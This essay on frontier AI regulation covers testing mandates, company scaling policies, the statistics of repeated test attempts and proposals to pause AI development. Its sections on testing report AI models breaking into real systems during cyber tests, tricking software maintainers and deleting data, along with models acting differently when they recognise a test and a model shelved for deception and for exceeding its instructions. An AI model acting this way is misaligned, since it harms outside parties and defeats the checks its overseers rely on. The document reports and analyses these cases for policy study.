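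SAFE would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people or companies. Scherer had proposed similar liability for uncertified systems, but as an alternative to approval, whereas SAFE would impose it alongside government testing.

Federal proposals have also changed in how they treat state laws. In September Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies asked the Senate not to trade strong state laws for weaker federal ones, and by December none of the three bills overrode stronger state rules. Jacobs calls SAFE "a floor – not a ceiling" and says its sponsors built it to adapt as the technology changes (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

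SAFE will need updating before most of it takes effect. The Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately, but most of the bill's other measures would start only after 18 months. Even if Congress passed it in January 2027, when the Democrats take control, and Trump signed it the same month, those measures would not start until July 2028. If algorithms improve threefold a year, a model that needs 10^26 training operations when the law passes could be matched with about 2 × 10^25 by the time the regular tests begin.

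## Mandatory testing before release

All three federal bills would let a regulator block a dangerous model, but the regulator can use that power well only if someone can tell which models are dangerous. A testing mandate requires developers or outside experts to check each covered model for dangerous abilities before release. Testing has an advantage over a compute threshold because it measures those abilities directly.

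### The proposal of 2023

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) set out the idea in detail. Shevlane's 20 co-authors included employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. He had proposed structured access a year earlier.

"Model evaluation for extreme risks" (2023) proposed two kinds of test. Dangerous-capability tests measure whether a model could cause extreme harm, for example by breaking into computer systems, helping to build a weapon or copying itself to other machines. Alignment tests measure whether it would tend to use such abilities harmfully. The paper's rule of thumb was that developers should treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm if somebody misused it or it pursued goals of its own.

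Most later debate has been about a simpler version:

1. The developer finishes a model.
2. Testers measure its dangerous abilities.
3. They compare the results with a limit.
4. If the model is below the limit, the developer can release it. If not, the developer adds safeguards or holds it back.

The paper itself asked for much more than the four-step version. Developers would test at intervals during training, keep testing after release, and test again when they fine-tuned a model or gave it new tools. The paper also suggested testing before a company used a model internally, such as for programming. It warned that testers could miss abilities, that a model could deliberately behave well during a test, and that people might trust the results too much. Most of the problems that have appeared since affect the four-step version more than the paper.

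### Testing institutes and proposed mandates

Britain set up what is now the AI Security Institute (AISI) in November 2023, and the United States soon followed with what is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both test models by agreement with developers, and neither can block a release on its own authority.

Compulsory testing took longer. Biden's order only required companies to report the tests they chose to run. S.B. 1047 would have required tests, and the EU now requires them for models in its top tier. Anthropic argued in March 2024 that the law should eventually require outside testing, but that it was "not obvious what would be appropriate or effective today". By June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted binding tests by qualified outsiders, according to *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of a California bill by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer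 Protection. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Amodei compared models to aircraft and wanted the government to block or reverse the release of any model that failed the tests.

His proposal would apply to models above a compute threshold. Testing therefore doesn't solve the threshold problem, because someone still has to decide which models to test.

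### What a single score leaves out

A model's test scores depend heavily on how much inference compute the testers allow, which tools they provide and what training the developer adds later. This undermines the first assumption behind a single test, that its result describes the model.

| Model and test | Conditions | Score |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's V3 base model, school mathematics contest | One answer per question | About 16% |
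| The same model after reinforcement learning (R1-Zero) | One answer per question | 71% |
| R1-Zero | Majority vote among 64 answers | 87% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, real programming problems | Relevant files supplied, no tools | 1.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Tools for searching, editing and running code | 12.5% |

The vote raised R1-Zero's score by 16 percentage points without changing its weights. The programming scores come from researchers at Princeton, who improved GPT-4 Turbo's result almost tenfold in 2024 by giving it a better way to work with files.

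For cyberattacks, the number of attempts matters too. If a model succeeds on a fraction p of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance that it succeeds at least once in k attempts is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a regulator bars the release of any model that breaks into a simulated company network on more than 10% of attempts. A model that succeeds on 2% would pass, but an attacker who can automate attempts will make more than one. If attempts were independent, the model would have an 18% chance of getting in at least once in 10 attempts and an 87% chance in 100. Real attempts aren't fully independent, since a model may fail for the same reason every time, so the actual chances may be lower.

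Small tests also miss rare successes. If the testers run this model 20 times, they have a 67% chance of seeing no break-in. If they see none, the true success rate could still be as high as about 14%, at the 95% confidence level. They would need roughly 300 failed attempts in a row to be equally confident that the rate was below 1%.

Caparelli Piochi's *The Inference Gap* proposes running dangerous-capability tests at the largest inference budget the developer will let customers use. It cites evidence that a smaller model with extended reasoning can beat a model 14 times its size running at standard settings. This is a good fix for hosted models, though expensive because the testers have to pay for the extra inference. It doesn't work for open weights, since their developer can't set a maximum budget. Customers may also still connect a hosted model to tools the testers never tried.

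### How quickly tests wear out

A test is useful only while some models fail it. In November 2023 researchers published a set of graduate-level science questions with four possible answers each, so guessing would give 25%. GPT-4 got 39%, and specialists in the relevant subjects got 65%. About a year later o1 got 77% on the hardest part of the set, and by late 2025 the best models were above 90%. When the programming problems in the table came out in October 2023, the best model solved about 2% of them. Two years later, leading models solved around 80% of a selection that people had checked for errors.

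Tests for dangerous capabilities can stop being useful in the same way as these benchmarks of general ability. If a model does badly on questions about viruses despite the testers' best efforts, it probably can't help much with a biological weapon. If it does well, it may still not be able to help much, because making a weapon also takes laboratory skill that the questions don't cover. Once every new model does well, the regulator can no longer use the test to clear any of them, and has to choose between restricting all of them and paying for harder tests, such as experiments in which people try laboratory work with a model's help.

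Shevlane and colleagues therefore wanted tests that covered a wide range of difficulty. They also suggested keeping some tests private, because a developer may train on published questions, either by accident or to pass the test. That risk is a good reason for the June 2026 order to classify its cyber benchmark.

### Behaviour in tests and in use

Another assumption is that a model behaves in tests as it does in use. Current models can often recognise a test, and some behave differently when they do. Nobody can yet say how reliably good behaviour in a test predicts good behaviour elsewhere. Anthropic says that building alignment tests representative of real use is an open research problem.

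Reading a model's reasoning helps but is not conclusive. Caparelli Piochi notes that the reasoning a model shows can differ from what determined its answer, and that some companies hide the reasoning from outsiders altogether.

In Anthropic's 2026 incidents, one of its models attacked real systems while describing its surroundings as a simulation. Discussion of test awareness usually concerns the opposite case, in which models behave better because they suspect a test.

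### Four break-ins during testing

A check at release also comes too late to prevent harm that a model does during earlier tests. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into outside systems in three incidents during cybersecurity tests. It had reviewed 141,006 test runs after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. In August it found a fourth incident, which had gone unnoticed since January.

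In all four cases, the model's task was to find a secret piece of information on a target machine in a fictional scenario. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but an outside partner had mistakenly left the connection open when setting up the tests. The runs lasted 10 to 34 hours.

| Model | What it did | How it interpreted its surroundings |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public software library. 15 systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one to enter a security company's database | Repeatedly described them as a simulation, despite strong evidence against this |
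| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company that shared a name with the fictional target, copied user data in bulk and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
| An internal research model | Broke into third parties' accounts | Thought it was on a copy of the internet, then realised it was not and stopped |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into third parties' systems after failing to abort its task | Anthropic has not yet studied this case in depth |

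In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, since the models seemed to believe their targets were simulated. It later withdrew that explanation. When its researchers restarted Mythos 5 partway through the incident and made it clearer that the network was real, the model mostly carried on. It stopped only when they gave it unambiguous evidence. Anthropic now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning and recklessness, though it found no attempt by the models to hide evidence or pursue a goal beyond the assigned task.

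Anthropic's pre-release checks "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present." The company had never tested its models on a cyber exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its permitted scope. It has since built one, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs and two newer models did so in about 30%. This test is also a simulation, so Anthropic is cautious about drawing conclusions from it about real behaviour.

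A check before release would have come too late for these victims, because the testing itself caused the harm. Testers turn off a model's cyber safeguards to find out what it can do, so it is less restrained during a test than when customers use it. A law that simply required more tests would create more opportunities for such accidents. Shevlane and colleagues listed harm during testing as a hazard in 2023, and mentioned that testers had used GPT-4 to send deceptive messages to a worker hired online.

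Outside testers had similar trouble. AISI reported 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its cyber tests, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*). The actions included creating false identities and trying to trick maintainers of real software. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access. A Meta model also broke into another company's systems during a test, after the testing firm Irregular made an error in setting it up. Irregular called it the same kind of error that Anthropic had disclosed the week before.

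Anthropic believes that properly isolated test environments would have prevented its four incidents. Rules for testers could therefore remove much of this danger. Surprising model behavior is harder to address, because test writers can only test situations they have thought of.

### Testing more often and earlier

Newer proposals would require repeated tests, starting before release. The SAFE AI Act draft, for example, would require tests before a company uses a model internally. These requirements address changes made to a model after its first test and harm it could cause before customers get it, but they do little about tests that are no longer useful or models that behave differently when tested.

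Investigators can find problems by searching records of what models have done. Anthropic found its incidents this way. It later widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. It has also given METR, an independent AI evaluator, access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks. Such investigations can uncover behaviour that nobody thought to test for, but only after it has happened.

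Automated monitoring could stop some of this behaviour earlier. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably caught it in these incidents. But other monitors, which read a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's reasoning led them to classify its targets as simulated.

### California's independent verifiers

S.B. 53 relies on companies to test their own models. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objected that the law had no way to verify that companies kept their commitments and no standard for judging those commitments. A company that found a serious risk in a model already in use would not have to reduce that risk.

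In September 2026 California enacted two laws on outside checks of AI. Under SB 813, the state's Government Operations Agency can designate "independent verification organisations" with expertise in assessing AI risks. It has until January 2028 to publish the criteria. Under AB 1405, the agency must set up a public register of AI auditors by January 2029, and from then on only registered auditors may sell audits of compliance with state law. Illinois's compulsory audits begin a year before California's register is due.

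Legislators weakened both bills on the way, as the successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) and CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) show:

| | Earlier version | Law as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Standards for AI systems | A state commission would write them and review them every year | No commission. Working groups help the agency identify standards |
| Benefit to a developer that passes | A defence against injury claims, later reduced to a presumption of reasonable care | A court may consider the audit, but it does not decide the case |
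| What an audit covers | Whether a system meets minimum requirements, including safety | Whether the company's internal controls satisfy state law |
| Auditors' jobs | No employment with the audited company for 12 months before or after | No seeking or accepting a job there during the audit |

Removing the liability defence from SB 813 probably improved the bill, since a weak certificate could have protected a company from liability to people it harmed. But the change also removed the main reason for a developer to seek certification, and the bill does not require anyone to hire a verifier. A verifier may charge the developer it assesses as long as the fee does not depend on the result, but a strict verifier could still lose the next contract to a lenient one.

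The two laws mostly prepare for a future mandate. If the legislature makes independent testing compulsory, as the state's November review recommends, SB 813's verifiers would be the obvious choice to do it, though they would still need standards to test against.

### The White House framework

President Trump's June order told agencies to create a voluntary review that takes place shortly before a model's release, and let the director of the National Security Agency decide which models it covered. The order gave the government no power to approve or block a release, as Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) explains.

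On 4 August officials privately presented the finished framework to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and a few other companies. They did not publish it, so its contents are known only from press reports. The framework reportedly covers closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose a national security risk, but defines neither condition clearly. Developers may submit a model up to 30 days before release. The framework excludes open-weight models, though the Center for AI Safety noted a report the following week that the White House planned to add them once they reached the frontier.

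The government wants companies to submit models as close to release as possible. The results then apply to nearly the same model that customers will get, but a company can use the model internally for months before anyone reviews it. Models in testing carried out a series of break-ins over the summer, so a review this close to release comes too late for much of the danger. During the review, the framework reportedly restricts the company's own staff from using the model. Transformer's *A secret AI framework won’t work* reports a warning from John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, that companies could respond by using earlier, less safe versions internally.

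Supporters and opponents of regulation both objected to the secrecy. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, which is sceptical of regulation, accepted that the government might need to classify its benchmark but saw no good reason to hide how the programme works. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation argued that outsiders can't hold companies to rules they haven't seen. Nolan reports that some smaller developers feared customers would prefer closed models that appeared to have government approval. Stan (2026) writes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that open-source developers had mostly been left out of the preview.

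The framework is also less voluntary than it looks. The government had already used export controls against Anthropic's models, so a company that declines a review has reason to fear harsher action. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, another critic of regulation, called the framework a "de facto licensing regime".

### Who failed to prepare the standards

A Semafor column suggested that no good test method existed yet, so the government wasn't hiding one. Joshua Achiam, a former OpenAI researcher, blames the safety field for failing to prepare release standards that anyone could use. Others reply that such standards had few backers.

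The field's own documents offer some support for Achiam's view. The 2023 paper listed nine kinds of dangerous ability and described a process for testing them, but it set no pass mark. Anthropic, which had been testing its models for years, said in 2024 that it did not know which standards would work. Even in 2026, California's Chamber of Commerce opposed AB 1405 as premature on the grounds that auditors had no objective standards to follow, according to Citizen Portal.

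There is also good evidence for the reply. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have legally required testing. Industry groups objected to auditors because there were no standards, but trade associations also opposed SB 813 when it still included a commission to write them. The final law has no commission.

Weak political support helps explain why governments adopted no standard, but it is a weaker explanation for why nobody had a good draft ready. Researchers didn't need a new law to propose how many attempts a cyber test should include, which tools the model should have and how to isolate the network. Achiam's criticism seems fair on these points. Choosing the limit was harder because it required results from the newest models, which the companies controlled. Anthropic argued in 2024 that people would learn which standards worked by trying out a testing regime, and there was little chance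 to try one without political support.

More support might not have produced a usable standard for alignment by now. Anthropic had full access to its own models and strong reasons to find the problem, but its tests still missed what Mythos 5 would do on a real network.

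## Company promises to stop at a danger level

No government had set a limit for dangerous models by the autumn of 2023, so some companies wrote their own. They usually promise to have specific safeguards in place if a model reaches a specified ability, and to stop training or hold back the release if those safeguards aren't ready. This requires little of a company while its models are weak, so people who disagree about when AI will become dangerous can still agree on it.

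A promise to stop at a danger level works only if the company can tell when a model has reached that level, knows by then which safeguards are enough, and is still willing to stop if competitors carry on.

### The promises of 2023 and 2024

Anthropic (2023) published its first Responsible Scaling Policy that September. It borrowed the idea of numbered levels from laboratories that handle dangerous organisms:

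- AI Safety Level 1 (ASL-1) covers systems that plainly can't cause a catastrophe, such as a chess program.
- ASL-2 covers models with early signs of dangerous abilities, such as weapons information too unreliable to use. Anthropic put Claude 2, its model at the time, here.
- ASL-3 covers models that substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, compared with search engines and textbooks, or that succeed at half of a list of tasks related to copying themselves. Before training one, Anthropic would make its weights hard for criminals to steal. Before releasing one, it would have experts try, and fail, to get catastrophic help from it.
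- ASL-4 had no definition yet. Anthropic promised to write one before it trained an ASL-3 model.

Anthropic left a margin so that it would stop before reaching each danger level. It would test a model every time effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods) grew fourfold, and it aimed to make the tests trigger at one-sixth of the effective compute at which the model would become dangerous. If a model just missed triggering the tests, its effective compute could then grow fourfold before the next round and still be below the danger level.

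Anthropic promised to pause training if a model's test results crossed a warning threshold before the safeguards were ready. If a model had already passed the next level, the company would lock down the weights and consider deleting them. It expected to loosen these rules substantially only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement for the British government, called the promise to pause perhaps the most notable part of the policy.

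OpenAI followed in December 2023 with its Preparedness Framework. It rated models as low, medium, high or critical risk in four categories: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. OpenAI would release a model only if it scored medium or below after safeguards, and would develop it further only if it scored high or below.

The Seoul commitments of May 2024 extended the idea to most of the large developers. Each company promised to publish its own thresholds for intolerable risk by the next summit, in February 2025. It also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it couldn't keep the risks below those thresholds. No government gained the power to check the thresholds or enforce the promise.

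### Anthropic's policy in 2023 and 2026

| Clause | Version 1.0, September 2023 | Version 3.4, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons trigger | Substantially more risk of catastrophic misuse than with search engines and textbooks | Significant help for people with basic technical training, and a separate threshold for novel weapons |
| Autonomy trigger | 50% success on self-replication tasks | Wide access and enough independence to make serious sabotage plausible |
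| AI research trigger | An early guess at what ASL-4 might include | Models could replace all of Anthropic's researchers, or AI progress doubles in speed |
| Testing | Every fourfold growth in effective compute and every three months | Risk Reports every three to six months, with extra analyses for much more capable models |
| Safeguards for later levels | Anthropic will define them one level ahead | Anthropic lists its own plans, and separately what the whole industry should achieve |
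| Safeguards not ready | Pause training, delay release | Delay only in two situations that depend on competitors |
| Outside review | Experts help design and run tests | Required for heavily redacted reports on "highly capable" models |

The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* still committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Anthropic dropped this promise to pause in February 2026, 29 months after making it. GovAI, a research institute, notes in its comparison *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company did not lower any safeguard already in place.

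Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires the company to delay if it has, or will soon have, a model that meets the AI research trigger and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close. It must also delay if all the competitors with such models can show that they have contained the risk and Anthropic can't yet match them. Neither condition covers a close race in which one competitor is careless or just secretive, which seems the most likely situation. In that case, Anthropic promises only to "strongly consider" pausing.

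### OpenAI's framework in 2023 and 2025

| Clause | First version, December 2023 | Version 2, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Categories that can block a release | Cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, autonomy | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement |
| Levels | Low, medium, high, critical | High and critical |
| Release | Medium risk or below, after safeguards | High-capability models allowed with sufficient safeguards |
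| Further development | High risk or below, after safeguards | Critical models need safeguards during development too |
| If a competitor releases a dangerous model | No exception | OpenAI may adjust its requirements |

OpenAI's new release rule is a smaller change than Fortune (2025) suggested when it reported the end of a promise never to release anything above medium risk. The old limit applied after safeguards, so OpenAI could already release a model with high-risk abilities if it judged that its safeguards had brought the risk down to medium. The new version is clearer because it treats abilities and safeguards separately, but it also leaves OpenAI to decide which safeguards are sufficient. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical comparison posted online, welcomes the clearer structure and the attention to misaligned models used inside the company, but objects that the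 framework "isn't much of a commitment" because it sets no level of assurance for the safeguards.

OpenAI wrote in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that safety would increasingly depend on having the right safeguards in the real world. It removed persuasion from the framework because it thought the risk didn't fit its definition of severe harm, and planned to limit political uses through its terms of service instead. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, agreed that society has to deal with much of the problem but didn't think this excused OpenAI. The old critical level for persuasion described a model that could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests, which seems severe enough to fit the definition.

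The exception for competitors is the more important change. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce any adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. Even so, the least careful company can now influence OpenAI's own standard.

### Ability levels that proved hard to measure

Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons for its February rewrite: unclear thresholds, safeguards that one company couldn't deliver alone, and a political climate that favoured competition over regulation.

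Biological risk is an example of how hard it can be to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. By early 2026, Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests, so the tests no longer showed whether the risk was low or high. Anthropic supported a long trial in a real laboratory, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time it ended. The company applied the ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution, but its uncertainty made it harder to persuade others to act.

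The AI research threshold has been even harder to define. Anthropic added it in October 2024, split it in two in March 2025, and reworded it in February, April and July 2026. The current version concerns a doubling of the speed of progress. In Anthropic's example, computation and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, so effective compute grows ninefold. With two such years of progress in one year, it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9).

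The July change excluded a case in which AI already does much of the work behind AI progress. Suppose effective compute still grows ninefold a year, but would have grown only threefold without AI's help. AI has then doubled the speed of progress, because ninefold growth equals two threefold increases (3 × 3 = 9). The threshold still isn't met, because progress is no faster than before. The exclusion is defensible, since Anthropic wants the threshold to catch runaway self-improvement, not a steady trend.

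In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the version of the threshold then in force, but found it increasingly hard to rule out with confidence that the model had. On 9 November, the company published an assessment that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had probably not met the threshold. The next day, it told investors that it had now met the threshold, based on the models it expected to build rather than those it had (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*).

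METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published that month, that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the threshold. Outsiders can't easily settle whether they had. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) records that much of the confidential evidence could plausibly be read in several ways, and that Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative.

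These measurement problems are technical staleness, at least in part. In 2023 the tests gave a clear answer, because Claude 2 was well below ASL-3. They stopped doing so as models improved. Some of the details went out of date faster:

- Anthropic suggested tracking effective compute through a model's loss on a test set. Loss barely registers the gains from reasoning training, although the three-monthly tests might have caught them.
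- It defined ASL-3 to include abilities that someone could draw out with further training costing less than 1% of the original. The reinforcement learning behind DeepSeek's R1-Zero cost several times that share.
- Its sixfold margin required a forecast of how abilities would grow. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that it could not make such forecasts with confidence, and that it had not designed its tests in one area to provide the margin.

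Anthropic removed the 1% figure and the sixfold margin in October 2024, a month after OpenAI announced o1. Anthropic explained that specific methods may become outdated as research moves on.

### Safeguards that nobody had specified

Anthropic knew in 2023 that it could not describe the safeguards for ASL-4, and promised to define each level before training models at the level below. It withdrew that promise on 31 March 2025, saying that dangerous abilities don't arrive in neat groups. In May it activated the ASL-3 safeguards without having defined ASL-4 as first planned.

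That same month, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders stealing a model. Anthropic argued that the main danger at this level was many people using a model without its safeguards, and that they were more likely to do so by tricking the safeguards than by stealing the model. This is a reasonable argument about biological misuse, but a company that revises a standard just before it has to meet it will struggle to show that it had the argument before it decided on the change.

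Some of the safeguards for higher levels may be impossible for any company to achieve. Anthropic cites a study by RAND, an American research organisation, which found that stopping the best-resourced state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to meet, but thought this would go against the purpose of the policy.

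Anthropic's promise failed mostly because the company wrongly predicted that it would know what to require by the time it mattered. There was no specification to go out of date. The replacement calls for developers to give a strong argument that a model is safe, without listing the controls. That should age better, but it also makes it much harder for outsiders to tell when a company has failed to provide such an argument.

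### The cost of stopping alone

Competition made companies less willing to keep the promise, but it did not stop the promise from working, because a pause in training has the same effect on a model whether or not a competitor also pauses. If competitors keep training, though, the company loses more by pausing, and the pause does less to reduce the danger to the world.

Anthropic argues that if careful developers stop and careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace, and the world may end up less safe. According to Semafor, one of its executives told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In a statement to Business Insider, quoted by Firstpost, the company also cited a lack of effective regulation.

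The argument is serious, but it could have been made in 2023. Anthropic even addressed it in a footnote to its first policy, which ruled out using other companies' models to excuse a catastrophic risk from its own. Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, but it described loosening it only in an extreme emergency. In 2026 it acknowledged that the situation it feared, with one developer pausing while others raced ahead, had "not yet arisen".

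Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders concluded Anthropic had broken its word. Their case is strong on the promise to pause, because people had reason to read that promise as unconditional.

Nine months later, Anthropic slowed down even without the promise. It put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (Slashdot, 2026, *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws*). It also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, presents these steps as voluntary and unilateral, though he still thinks that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable. Anthropic evidently could manage a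 short delay, which is some evidence against the view that competition prevents a company from acting alone, but little evidence about whether one could pause for a year.

### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had also held back a model that autumn. It planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 and expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help (Gangwar 2026: *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). On 28 September the company confirmed that it would not release the model because it "didn’t quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had done badly in alignment tests. It was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to exceed its instructions to finish a task.

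This is good evidence that a company will sometimes give up a product for safety reasons during a race. It is weaker evidence for conditional promises, because none of the three categories in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is about deception, so the published danger levels don't obviously explain the decision. OpenAI seems to have applied a broader internal standard, and outsiders can't tell what that standard was or whether an earlier model passed a lower one.

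The decision was also a smaller sacrifice than the pauses that companies promised in 2023. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra only weeks before, so it lost an upgrade but kept its main product. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gives OpenAI credit but objects that a private company shouldn't make the decision. The same people who judged the model could have changed the standard. If they had lowered it slightly and released GPT-6.1 Astra, outsiders would have had no broken promise to cite.

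The best evidence that a written promise changed a company's behaviour comes from Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic says the policy pushed it to build more accurate filters for dangerous biological requests, because its own rules would otherwise have barred it from releasing its models. This is the company's own account, but it fits the dates. The promise worked when the required safeguards were difficult but affordable, and Anthropic withdrew it before it had to meet the more expensive ones.

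### Which parts became law

California, New York and Illinois now require large developers to publish a safety framework, which was previously voluntary. Each company still chooses its own thresholds and can change them, though California's S.B. 53 requires it to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. None of the three states made the promise to stop a legal requirement.

The EU came closer to holding companies to a promise to stop. Companies that sign its code of practice agree to go ahead with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. They write the criteria themselves, but the AI Office can question how the companies apply them. Nobody could do that under the Seoul commitments.

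Anthropic deals with these laws in a compliance framework separate from its better-known safety policy. OpenAI (2026) published its own compliance framework that May and described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation for its approach, including practices that go beyond the law. The companies can therefore keep their more ambitious promises in a document that regulators don't enforce.

The law has brought back one trigger that OpenAI had dropped. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its compliance document, includes risk tiers for harmful manipulation, which closely resembles the persuasion category OpenAI removed in 2025. The EU's code requires signatories to assess that risk, so OpenAI can't drop it again just by rewriting its own policy.

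## Pauses and limits on the pace of development

If one company stops alone, the only effect may be that a competitor overtakes it, so since 2023 people have proposed that all the leading developers stop or slow down together. The first proposal would have halted the training of larger models. The 2026 proposals are mostly meant to limit the pace of AI research, because AI systems now do a growing share of it.

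### The letter of March 2023

The Future of Life Institute published its pause letter on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The letter called on every lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, immediately and for at least six months. Labs could keep running their existing models and working on smaller ones. During the pause, labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, and outside experts would audit whether labs followed them.

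The signatories said less about how to verify the pause itself. They wanted it to be "public and verifiable" and to include all the key companies, with governments imposing a moratorium if the companies didn't agree quickly. But they didn't name an inspector or a method for finding out what a lab was training.

The March 2023 open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments" called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. More than 30,000 people eventually signed it, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. No leading lab paused. Google kept training its Gemini models, and Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, announced his own AI company, xAI, that July. Sam Altman said in April that OpenAI wasn't yet training GPT-5, but he complained that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. No government imposed a moratorium,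 and the six months would have ended in September.

### What supporters and critics argued

Supporters' best argument for a joint pause was that it would let labs slow down without losing ground to each other. A lab that slowed down alone could expect to fall behind, even if all the labs would have preferred to go slower. Supporters also argued that nobody, including the developers, could explain or predict what the newest models could do.

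The letter's critics disagreed with each other. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, didn't sign because he thought six months was far too short and wanted an indefinite worldwide halt. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two other researchers objected that the letter focused on imagined future minds and ignored harm that AI companies were already causing, such as exploiting workers.

Others expected a pause only to postpone progress. Chips would get cheaper and researchers would find better methods in the meantime, so the first training run after the pause would produce a bigger jump. The forum user gw thinks OpenAI's sudden gains in pretraining in 2026 came from two years of unused research. If so, OpenAI may have demonstrated this effect by accident.

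In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that a pause "made little sense" in 2023 because labs could not have used the time. The models of that year couldn't act coherently as agents or deceive anyone much, and he compares studying their alignment to learning human psychology from bacteria. He has a point about experiments, but the signatories mainly wanted the six months for writing standards, and regulators still had no agreed standards when they wanted them in 2026. The time would have had a use, though six months might have been too short for writing standards as well.

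### A limit on run size and the reasoning models

The proposed six-month pause would have ended a year before OpenAI announced o1, so it could not have affected o1. A more useful question is what would have happened if governments had imposed the pause and kept it in force.

Inspectors enforcing a pause on systems "more powerful than GPT-4" would have had to decide what that phrase meant. Taken literally, it covers o1, which was clearly more powerful. But nobody can measure a model's power until it exists, so inspectors would have needed something to check beforehand. The obvious choice was the size of the training run, measured in operations, which outside estimates put at about 2 × 10^25 for GPT-4.

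DeepSeek could have trained its reasoning model R1 without coming near that limit. R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). That is a fifth of GPT-4's total, yet R1 did far better than GPT-4 on graduate-level science questions.

The case of o1 is less certain, because OpenAI hasn't published how much computation it used to train GPT-4o, the model o1 probably started from. If GPT-4o exceeded the limit, OpenAI would have needed a smaller starting model, which would have taken some extra time and made o1 somewhat less capable. The reasoning training added little computation. A limit at GPT-4's size would therefore probably have delayed o1 without stopping it.

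In 2023, a limit on the size of pretraining runs would have blocked most of the progress people expected. By 2025, a lab could obey such a limit and still improve its models through post-training, longer reasoning and better algorithms. The letter's wording would still have covered those models, but limiting pretraining, the only practical way to enforce it, would no longer have stopped labs from building them.

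### MIRI's draft agreement

In late 2025 tens of thousands of people signed another statement, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI much smarter than people at every intellectual task) until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could do it safely. That November, MIRI's technical governance team published a draft treaty that works out what such a ban would involve.

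The United States and China would lead a coalition and press other countries to join. The main rules are:

- Nobody may train a model with more than 10^24 operations.
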